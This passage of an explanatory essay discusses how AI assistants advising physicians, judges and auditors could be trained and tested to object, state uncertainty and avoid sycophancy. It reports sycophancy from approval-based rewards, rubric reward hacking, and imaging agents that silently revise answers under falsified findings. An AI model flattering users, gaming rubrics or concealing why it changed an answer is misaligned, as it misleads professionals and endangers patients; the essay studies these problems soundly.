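In an ordinary chat app, only the developer can protect third parties, so it should train the model to be honest, calibrated and willing to point out grave dangers to other people, whoever the user is. The professional should not be able to turn off those warnings in advance by typing "never comment on my prescriptions", because the patient hasn't agreed to give them up.

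A rule's rank determines whether a user can override it. Mowshowitz notes that in October OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. He regrets the change, although he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged it to make no functional difference. If an assistant can enter prescriptions, the prescriber alone should not be able to override a rule that protects patients.

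The operator is better placed to decide when staff must record a view first, which objections should interrupt them and what the software should log, because it knows its staff and can test the assistant on its own cases. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude, on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. Relying on the market works tolerably well when the rules affect the users themselves, but patients rarely choose a hospital for its AI assistant, and defendants can't choose their court. Competition might even reward the vendor whose assistant interrupts least, including when an interruption would have saved someone.

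Professional bodies and regulators can set rules for assistants that the market doesn't supply. A medical college could list the errors that an assistant must always raise, and a court administration could decide when judges may ask an assistant for a verdict. Existing judicial and audit guidance mostly covers which tasks are permitted and who is responsible, and developers have little outside help with the rest. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write rules for a model's behaviour, and offers some of its own.

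Operators should also publish the instructions they give their assistants for binding decisions, except for details that would compromise security or privacy. A defence lawyer who knew that the court's assistant summarised every case without recommending a sentence could check whether the summary was fair. A patients' group could object if a hospital had told its assistant to mention only the most urgent drug interactions, and the hospital would have to explain why.

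## How could the behaviour be trained?

A rule for binding decisions protects patients only if the model follows it, and a model learns most of its habits in training. Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, it writes several replies to the same prompt, people or software score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

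Reinforcement learning that scores responses by users' approval rewards agreement and speed. A physician who expected a quick yes may give a thumbs-down to an objection, even one that prevents a fatal prescription. The radiologists in the Fogliato study rated the AI lower for speed when they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, although this took them almost no extra time. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, points out that users' experience of an AI may not match how appropriately they rely on it.

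### When approval is the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and the users who tried the model liked it. Their approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people may like a model that is too eager to please them. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

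*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic. If replies that agree with the user receive a higher average reward than those that don't, training makes agreement more common. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This would not remove sycophancy the model had already learned.

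Most of a model's sycophancy may be present before it is trained on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns one unusual reward in a much larger model. But they suggest that a developer who fixes the reward also has to check the example replies for needless agreement.

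Researchers still disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to measurement. Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't separate how strongly the user's claim influences it from how firmly it held the answer to begin with. The later stages of training mostly affect how firmly the model holds its initial answer.

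### Instructions in the operator's prompt

The easiest method is to instruct the model without retraining it. An operator can write an instruction, try it on fifty old cases and revise it the same day. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives two examples of such instructions. One gently asks the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The other tells it to treat claims as "hypotheses to evaluate" and not to change its answer merely because the user pushes back.

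Instructions suit anything specific to one workplace, such as a list of drug combinations that the assistant must always raise. They are less reliable against habits the model learned in training. In the Everett trial, for example, the system prompt failed to keep the AI's analysis independent. A workplace's instructions also don't apply when a physician uses an ordinary chat app.

### Written principles

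A developer can also write down how the model should behave and have the model generate its own training material from that description. In the original form of this technique, constitutional AI, the model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a principle and revises it. The developer then trains the model on the revisions.

Suppose the principle is that a serious danger to a third party should come first in a reply. In the opening case, the draft calls the antibiotic reasonable and doesn't mention electrolytes until its fifth sentence. The critique is that the danger appears too late, and the revision opens with the potassium risk. After training on thousands of such revisions in different fields, the model should put the danger first without a critique.

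Anthropic has used and extended this kind of training since 2023. Claude now uses its constitution to generate conversations in which the document might be relevant, replies that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible replies. The constitution gives reasons as well as rules, which fits the company's preference for judgment over fixed rules. Anthropic's announcement of the constitution doesn't include measurements of how well this works, and the company acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match the document.

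The method depends on what the model has already learned. If it has never learned that the antibiotic raises potassium, it will find nothing wrong when it critiques the draft.

### Rubrics written by professionals

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the reply to a particular question. For the opening case, a physician might give 10 points for warning about the combined effect on potassium, 4 for suggesting an alternative, 3 for asking about recent blood tests, and 3 for not delaying the warning with a question. A reply that does everything except ask about blood tests earns 17 of 20 points, or a reward of 0.85. Another model, the verifier, checks replies against the criteria, so the developer can score thousands of them without asking a physician about each one.

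*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics for 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, three physicians chose the better of two replies. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to match the majority's choice, and physicians corrected them until two agreed. Any two physicians chose the same reply about 70 percent of the time, but a physician and the original user did so only 60 to 64 percent of the time. Training on users' approval would therefore have taught the model to give somewhat different medical answers from those physicians preferred.

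The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly five minutes and two dollars per question. Five minutes is not long to consider what a reply might leave out. Even so, training on the rubrics raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 5.2 to 22.9 percent on the hard version of HealthBench, which tests replies to realistic health questions. The team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, type of task and whether the user is a professional. *Health-SCORE* (2026) similarly uses general criteria, both as a training reward and as guidance when the model answers.

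A model can learn to satisfy the rubric without improving its answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models recheck the verifier's decisions. With a weak verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A common error was to credit an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the opening case, such a verifier might give full credit to a reply that mentions spironolactone but omits lisinopril.

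With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. But judges who scored replies without the rubric still preferred the model from before training. The trained model's replies were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward a reply for including something, so the model learns to include more. Professionals who write rubrics for binding decisions should therefore also deduct points for padding and unnecessary questions.

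### Rewards for faithful uncertainty

The uncertainty an assistant expresses should at least match the uncertainty it has. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Faithful calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, whereas ordinary calibration compares stated confidence with how often the model is right.

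Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. The training method rewards a model for stating its confidence faithfully, and gives extra weight to replies whose faithfulness the model can predict:

1. The model writes several replies to a question and attaches a confidence score to each sentence.
2. Software estimates the model's real confidence in each sentence from how well repeated answers agree with it.
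3. The software calculates *F*, the share of sentences whose stated score is close to that estimate.
4. The model predicts *F* for its own reply, and the software scores the prediction as *Z* = 1 − (predicted *F* − actual *F*)².
5. If a reply is more faithful than the average of its group, the software multiplies its lead by 1 + *Z*. Other replies get no such boost.

Suppose three of a reply's four sentences have faithful scores, so *F* is 0.75, and the reply is 0.2 points ahead of its group. If the model predicts 0.75, *Z* is 1 and the lead doubles to 0.4. If it predicts 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and the lead grows only to 0.35. Separate rewards for correct answers, ordinary calibration and format discourage the model from becoming more faithful but less accurate. Another model can then turn the scores into words that suit the reader.

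Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten question sets, including ones on mathematics and science. Faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and a lower Brier score is better.

| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 31% | 40% | 41% |
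| Llama 3.1 8B: Brier score | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B: accuracy | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B: Brier score | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Both small models ended up more faithful than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the larger models had a prompt designed to help them. Most of Qwen3's improvement came from the feedback, as ordinary reinforcement learning had made it slightly less faithful.

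Faithfulness is not enough for a physician, who also needs the model's confidence to reflect whether it is right. The feedback made Llama more faithful, but its Brier scores show that its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right than it was after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and reports 99 percent confidence is perfectly faithful. This method would therefore teach GPT-4o to sound sure of the harmful suggestions it kept repeating in the Lopez study.

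### Rewarding the final decision

The methods so far score the assistant's reply. A developer could instead score what the professional does after reading it:

***R* = *V* − *ct* − *sp***

*V* is the benefit of the final decision, *t* is the professional's time in minutes, and *c* is the cost of a minute. *p* is the probability of serious harm to someone else, and *s* is its severity. *V* excludes that harm so that the formula doesn't count it twice.

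An agreeable reply to the physician in the opening case approves the antibiotic and discusses the dose. Another reply objects, explains the danger and suggests a different drug. The figures used here to compare them are invented. Treating the infection is worth 10 points with the physician's antibiotic and 9 with the alternative, which may work slightly less well. Each minute spent subtracts 0.2 points. The physician's antibiotic has a 1 percent chance of causing a dangerous heart rhythm, with a severity of 1,000 points.

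| | Agreeable reply | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's rating of the reply, out of 5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Chance that the physician still prescribes the antibiotic | 90% | 20% |
| Benefit of the decision (*V*) | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Cost of time (*ct*) | 0.2 (1 minute) | 0.6 (3 minutes) |
| Expected harm (*sp*) | 9 | 2 |
| Reward (*R*) | **0.7** | **6.6** |

Training on this reward favours the objection over the agreeable reply, which training on approval would favour. The same formula can teach the assistant not to raise minor problems. If the severity were below about 157 points, the agreeable reply would earn the higher reward, because the harm avoided by objecting would no longer justify the time and the slightly weaker drug.

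*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) uses a similar formula. Its adviser receives the expert's provisional decision and estimates how likely the expert is to accept a contradiction. It withholds its advice if the expected improvement is smaller than a fixed penalty for each disagreement the expert has to resolve. In the earlier example with two diagnoses, the assistant was right in 20 of 35 disagreements and the physician in 15. If an error loses 10 points and the physician accepts 60 percent of contradictions, speaking up gains 0.6 × (20 − 15) ÷ 35 × 10, or about 0.86 points. The adviser should stay silent if the penalty is larger than that.

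The formula estimates how likely the expert is to accept advice from how confident the expert and the adviser are, so it gives right and wrong advice the same estimate when those confidence levels are the same. This leaves out any skill the expert has at telling right advice from wrong. The adviser gives its advice as simple rules, and the researchers tested it in simulations.

Other work also supports selective advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found in a large experiment that people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only where this was likely to help than when it always advised them. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms for learning when to withhold advice from someone who doesn't always follow it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making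 With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained policies on records of past decisions to choose which kind of support to give. These policies consistently improved people's accuracy but improved their learning only in some cases, so an assistant trained this way might not preserve professional skill.

A hospital could collect suitable records by saving each physician's plan before and after the assistant's reply. However, a record shows only what happened after the reply the physician received. To score other possible replies, developers often have another model play the user. This kind of reward also needs some measure of a good decision, which a court rarely has. For judges, a developer could instead reward a fair and complete account of both sides.

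### Helping where the professional errs

The idea of training a model to suit its human partner is older than today's assistants. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues described in 2018, a model either decides a case or passes it to a person. It uses records of its own and the person's mistakes to learn which cases to pass on. This method doesn't directly fit binding decisions, because the professional has to decide every case, but an assistant can stay silent on the cases that such a model would pass on.

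Training for complementarity makes a model most accurate where its partner tends to be wrong, even if it becomes less accurate elsewhere. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the assistant that scores 85 alone can correct 18 of the physician's 25 mistakes but is wrong on 8 cases the physician gets right. A complementary assistant might correct 23 mistakes but be wrong on 20 cases the physician gets right, so it would score only 78 alone.

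| | Assistant that scores 85 alone | Complementary assistant that scores 78 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Physician who resists most errors (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.2) | 89.6 | 91.7 |
| Physician who follows half of them (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5) | 87.2 | 85.7 |

Physicians who are good at spotting the weaker assistant's errors do better with it than with the stronger one, but other physicians do worse. A developer therefore has to know how users respond to bad advice before training an assistant to complement them.

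General-purpose language models don't seem to complement human judgment by default. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared predictions by people and language models in forecasting and social science, and found that their errors tended to go in the same direction. When errors overlap like this, people who don't know how good a model is can't easily be sure they will benefit from using it. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but didn't consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest explicitly training models to provide complementary information.

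In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read an existing recommendation and a text, such as a radiology report, and list findings in the text that should improve the decision. The model gets no reward for findings that aren't in the text, and full reward for listing nothing when no finding would help.

In one test, 232 online participants judged whether conversations were toxic. Their accuracy was 60.9 percent with these findings and 49.8 percent without them. Participants who saw a stronger model's direct verdicts scored 48.2 percent. This supports telling professionals what they may have overlooked as well as giving a verdict. A cardiologist and an internist reviewed a few heart cases and mostly agreed with the findings, but the cardiologist noticed that the model had missed one patient's history of heart problems.

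### What professionals have tried

Practising professionals have mainly tested the simplest method, in which researchers or the operator give instructions to a general-purpose model. Clinicians and judges used models set up this way in the Everett trial, Penda's clinics and the JudgeGPT study. Physicians helped write the rubrics and principles in *ClinAlign*, but the evidence that training on them works comes from benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested metacognitive feedback on question-answering datasets, and human raters compared only the wording of the hedges. The work on selective advice relies on experiments and simulations, and *ComplLLM* adds interviews with two physicians. None of the studies of training beyond instructions shows that practising professionals made better binding decisions.

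### How the training could go wrong

Simulated professionals may be more rational than real ones. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) shows that if people accept only advice that improves the decision, and considering it takes no effort, the best policy is to advise on every case. An assistant trained with such partners would comment on everything, as the model in Kano did, although real health workers there filtered its advice poorly. It is also risky to assume that the assistant is always right. *When not to help* (2025) describes how to plan when an AI should withhold advice, but it makes this assumption, so its simulated person can't be misled.

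Simulated users also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found them wordier, more polite and more informative than real customers. When GPT-4o played the user, it expressed uncertainty in 14.6 percent of its turns, twice the human rate. An assistant trained with such users would seldom meet a physician who is brief, impatient and confidently wrong.

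Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested with 283 people how the choice of user simulator in training affects the finished assistant. When the simulator was a model that merely played a user, people preferred the trained assistant to its untrained version 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The figure rose to 58 percent when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. A simulated physician should therefore learn from physicians' messages. But the study measured preference, so it doesn't show that realistic simulators lead to better decisions. To train for better decisions, the simulator would also have to copy how often physicians accept right and wrong advice, which developers could estimate from trials that plant errors in the assistant's advice.

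If the assistant is rewarded for asking questions, it may ask them in every conversation, even when it doesn't need to. A penalty for taking up the professional's time should prevent this, but only if the model learns to respond to it. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models asked for assistance even when it was certain to lower their score. Telling them about a penalty made several of them ask more often. Training reduced the losses from such choices by 59 to 87 percent, although the models became less consistent between situations with the same expected score. A developer could also train the assistant on pairs of cases that differ in one fact. For example, asking for a recent potassium result should lose points if the record contains one and gain points if it doesn't.

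Rewarding disagreement can likewise teach a model to disagree without good reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave way 32.9 points less often, but it became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Training both skills together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one alone.

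A physician often supplies evidence as a remark, such as "her potassium was normal this morning". Even before this training, the models corrected themselves less often when evidence came as a claim from the user than when the same evidence came as a reference note. The training cases should therefore include many where the professional is right, and the reward should depend on whether the assistant's answer is correct. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) suggests that a better balance is possible, because its method resisted sycophancy while three models still accepted between 65 and 80 percent of users' correct suggestions.

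Finally, the behaviour may disappear outside the profession used in training. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to imitate good replies to 3,000 health questions. It improved on those questions but not reliably on new ones, even within medicine. Other skills have transferred better. Liu and colleagues' training on trivia questions improved faithfulness in mathematics. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), models learned to recognise when they lacked the information to justify an action, and in many situations this carried over to fields they had not trained on.

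Transfer can also be harmful. An assistant trained on conversations with physicians to give its opinion at once might do the same with a judge who is still deciding, and one trained not to mention small drawbacks might say nothing when an auditor accepts management's figure. Developers should therefore train on examples from several professions and include users who never mention their job, like the nurse with the potassium drip.

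## How could the behaviour be tested?

A developer who has trained an assistant to object to dangerous prescriptions needs to test whether it does so and whether physicians then prescribe better. Software can check the assistant's responses to thousands of cases overnight, but only a study with physicians can show whether their prescribing improves.

| Test | What it can show | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
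| Benchmark | Whether the assistant's advice is right and safe | Potential harm, by severity |
| Adherence test | Whether the assistant follows a written rule | Share of replies that comply, rule by rule |
| Simulated conversation | How the assistant reacts to a professional's view | How often it gives up right answers and corrects wrong ones |
| Planted-error trial | What professionals do with right and wrong advice | Correct-switch and wrong-switch rates, and time |
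| Field trial | Whether decisions improve in real work | Harm to clients, time, and later performance without the assistant |

### Benchmarks for the assistant alone

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians wrote its conversations and helped score the replies. The conversations cover consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also included a disproportionate number of the hardest conversations.

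| | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |

The last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, though it has published the data so others can check.

To discourage padding, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

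A high score reveals little about the behaviours at issue. Individual criteria can reward a prominent warning or an honest admission of doubt, but the total score doesn't show how often the model earned those points. A reply that asks for the physician's judgment and withholds the model's own answer would probably satisfy few criteria, so a developer who trained only for this score might train the model out of replying that way.

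*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) separates some of these qualities. Physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 questions without knowing which system had written each one. They rated accuracy, usefulness, source quality and how easily they could verify the answer. The questions came from users of OpenEvidence, one of the four systems, so they may suit it better than the others.

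*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures harm from models' medical recommendations. It uses 100 real cases in which a physician wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a course of nitrofurantoin, by how far the benefit outweighs the harm and how severe the harm could be. A model loses points for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one.

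The score combines precision (the share of recommended actions that are right) and recall (the share of necessary actions that the model recommends), and gives more weight to actions with more severe consequences:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

If a reply's recommendations are all correct but cover only half of what the patient needs, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

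Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

NOHARM therefore rewards an assistant for mentioning the potassium, but it scores only the recommended actions, so an assistant gets no credit for stating a disagreement plainly or for accurate confidence. An assistant that only asked about the physician's reasoning would presumably score the same as one that did nothing, even if the question led the physician to the right treatment.

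Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians, which shows why a benchmark can't replace a trial. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than physicians without AI but worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out appropriate actions that the model had recommended. If they had included those actions, their plans would have scored higher than the model's.

### Does the model follow its written rules?

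A hospital that tells its assistant to put serious dangers first can test whether it follows that instruction. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of test for rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model writes prompts to test a rule, the tested model replies, and a judge model decides whether each reply complies. When a developer's own model served as the judge, average compliance with that developer's rules was 81.6 percent for Anthropic, 75.9 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google.

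The 16 tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't describe current ones. The figures also aren't failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies. With only 20 prompts per rule, the result for any single rule is imprecise. If 16 of 20 replies comply, the margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. An operator who wants a margin of 4 points needs about 400 prompts for each rule.

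A judge model can also apply a rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm asked for a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would prevent the harm. Similarly, under a rule such as "ask for the physician's view before answering", a judge might fail an assistant that immediately tells a physician what to do for a collapsing patient. Professionals should therefore check a sample of the verdicts, particularly the failures.

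Developers can also train a model on situations so similar to the test that it passes without having learned the general behaviour. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training had finished, which is a useful precaution. A hospital could similarly write new test cases each time it changes models.

### Simulated professionals, right and wrong

An assistant that follows a rule in its first reply may abandon it when the user objects. To test this, researchers can have the model answer, present it with a contrary view and ask again. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) used this method on AI agents that read medical images. Each agent committed to an answer, received a falsified finding and answered again. The agents did not disclose the revision in their written reasoning, so a tester has to compare the two answers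 instead of relying on the model's account.

A test with only false findings has a flaw, because an assistant that never changed its mind would get full marks. The simulated professional has to be right in some conversations and wrong in others, as in the Lopez study's comparison of expert and misleading views. The evidence should vary too:

| What the simulated physician does | What the assistant should do |
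|---|---|
| Is wrong and cites only experience | Keep its answer and briefly give the reason again |
| Is wrong and cites a real guideline that doesn't settle the question | Keep its answer and explain what the guideline leaves open |
| Is right and reports a new finding | Change its answer and say that the finding changed it |
| Is right but gives no reason | Become less confident and ask what the view is based on |

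Testers should report each row separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. They should also repeat some conversations with a user who claims no profession, to see whether the claim alone changes the answer.

OpenAI already uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, and reports the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. For prescribing, the better measure is the share of conversations that end with the right recommendation. If an assistant resists a mistaken physician nine times and gives in on the tenth, 90 percent of its messages comply, but the patient still gets the wrong drug.

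### Planting the errors

Trials can show what real professionals do with an assistant's advice, which simulations can't. But a good assistant may be wrong too rarely for researchers to learn how people handle its mistakes. In a pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Researchers can make mistakes frequent enough to study by planting errors or selecting cases that the AI gets wrong.

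A study that plants no errors may include too few cases where the physician is right and the AI wrong to measure the wrong-switch rate precisely. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues planted none, and it had only 48 such cases among 736 decisions. The overall correct-switch rate was 64.3 percent and the wrong-switch rate was 35.4 percent, but with so few cases the confidence interval for the wrong-switch rate ran from about 22 to 49 percent.

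Automation bias looks rarer than it is when the rate includes cases where the AI could not have misled the professional. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that pathologists switched to a wrong answer in 38 of 560 assessments, which it gives as an automation bias rate of 7 percent. But the AI could have misled them only when they were right at first and it was wrong, which rules out most of the assessments. If 100 of the 560 remained, the rate would be 38 percent. The pathologists also switched to a right answer only 29 times, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

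The planted errors should include omissions, since these made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. In the opening case, one version of the reply could recommend a dangerous drug, and another could approve the physician's choice of a dangerous drug without mentioning potassium.

### Why small trials can't settle the order of advice

In the Everett trial, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own judgment first scored 82 percent. Suppose that researchers scored every case as simply right or wrong and wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The number of independent cases they would need in each group is:

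**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. With 85 and 82 percent:

**n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,400**

The Everett trial had 108 cases in one group and 146 in the other. With so few cases, right-or-wrong scoring would have had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could have reliably detected only a gap of about 13 points or more.

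The requirement is higher still because cases from the same physician are not independent. A physician who does well on one case is likely to do well on the next, so six cases from one physician provide less information than one case from each of six physicians.

The Everett trial used a graded score with partial credit, which is more informative. Its confidence interval for the difference was 9.3 points wide. Detecting a 3-point difference reliably would require an interval about 4.2 points wide, which would take about 340 physicians instead of 70. A trial of the original size that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the order is unimportant.

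Researchers can recruit fewer physicians by having each one work under every condition, as Wu and colleagues did, because differences in ability between physicians then matter less. But if a physician has used three versions of an assistant, researchers can't tell which one affected the physician's unaided work months later.

### A better record or better care?

Field trials test the assistant with real clients and ordinary time pressure. Researchers still have to decide who judges the result, and a study in Nigeria by Abaluck and colleagues shows how much that choice matters. Health workers wrote plans before and after receiving a model's feedback, and physicians who had examined the patients rated both versions. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians rated the same plans from the written notes.

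| Effect of the model's feedback on | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Plans judged less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All the academic physicians' differences were statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' were. If the researchers had relied on the notes alone, they would have concluded that the assistant clearly improved care.

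A reviewer who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker overlooked or chose not to write down. An assistant that makes a note more complete and consistent will therefore look good, whether or not the plan suits the patient. In the Kenyan trial, too, records received better ratings without a clear benefit to patients.

But the on-site physicians weren't necessarily right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The 59 patients were also chosen mostly because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different.

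Laboratory tests gave the researchers evidence that didn't depend on either group's opinion. After the model's feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and these extra tests found one patient with each condition. Treatment for anaemia, urinary infection and malaria did not become significantly more accurate.

Written test cases can make an assistant look better than it would be with the notes its users write, because the cases usually contain the facts a good clinician would have collected. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its recommendations about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's plan.

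A field trial should therefore use at least one measure that doesn't come from the notes the assistant helped to write, such as a test result, a return visit or an independent examination. It should also record how much time the professional spends and, months later, test some decisions the professional makes without the assistant. Planting errors in real care would be unethical, but researchers could test bad advice on real cases if, as in the Nigerian study, the plans never affected treatment.

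### When there is no right answer

To judge a criminal sentence or an estimate of unpaid loans, researchers can measure consistency, sensitivity to irrelevant facts, and how often a reviewer overturns the decision, though all three measures can mislead. Researchers can't use switch rates for these decisions.

Consistency is the easiest property to measure and the easiest to misread. Suppose five auditors independently estimate a bank's losses at $40, $45, $50, $55 and $60 million. When they use an assistant whose answers reflect management's explanation, all five estimate $42 million. The estimates now agree, but their average has fallen from $50 million to $42 million, in management's favour. A test of consistency should therefore also compare the average with an estimate made from the records alone.

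Researchers test sensitivity to irrelevant facts by changing one and checking whether the decision changes. The war crimes experiment did this by making the defendant remorseful in one version and contemptuous in another. A test for auditors could have management defend the same figure in either a plain paragraph or a persuasive one that contains no new evidence. The NOHARM variants apply this idea to medicine, and every model did worse on them. Researchers should change relevant facts as well, such as a previous conviction or a fall in house prices, because an assistant that gives the same answer in every case would pass a test that changed only irrelevant ones.

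Reversal on review is the measure closest to how courts correct themselves. Appeals are too slow and selective to use as a test, so researchers could ask experienced judges to review a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones involved an assistant. The reviewers should read the whole file, just as examining a patient gives better evidence than reading a note. They shouldn't use the same assistant, because they may share its mistakes. Several reviewers should read each file, since even experienced lawyers often disagreed in the JudgeGPT study.

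### A trial of the three behaviours

No published trial has compared giving a plain answer with asking first, disagreeing openly and showing uncertainty. Prescribing is a good place to start because many prescribing errors can be checked against a clear right answer.

Each test case would consist of a patient's record and a colleague's draft prescription, which the physician has to sign or change. The draft lets the assistant disagree with something without requiring every physician to write a plan first, since that would turn all the groups into judgment-first groups. Researchers would randomly assign physicians to four versions of the assistant:

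| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | Gives its recommendation and the reason at once |
| Judgment first | Gives the same reply after the physician has entered a decision and a reason |
| Open disagreement | Makes the same recommendation, but opens with any disagreement with the draft and the danger it sees |
| Stated uncertainty | Makes the same recommendation, with its confidence and one finding that would change it |

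The trial would then run as follows:

1. A panel of specialists agrees on the right decision for each case and rates how much harm each possible mistake could do.
2. Every physician decides 12 cases without an assistant, to set a baseline.
3. For 12 weeks, the physicians work through practice cases with their version of the assistant. The panel has checked all the advice in these cases, because the physicians are still treating real patients and shouldn't take a planted falsehood back to the clinic.
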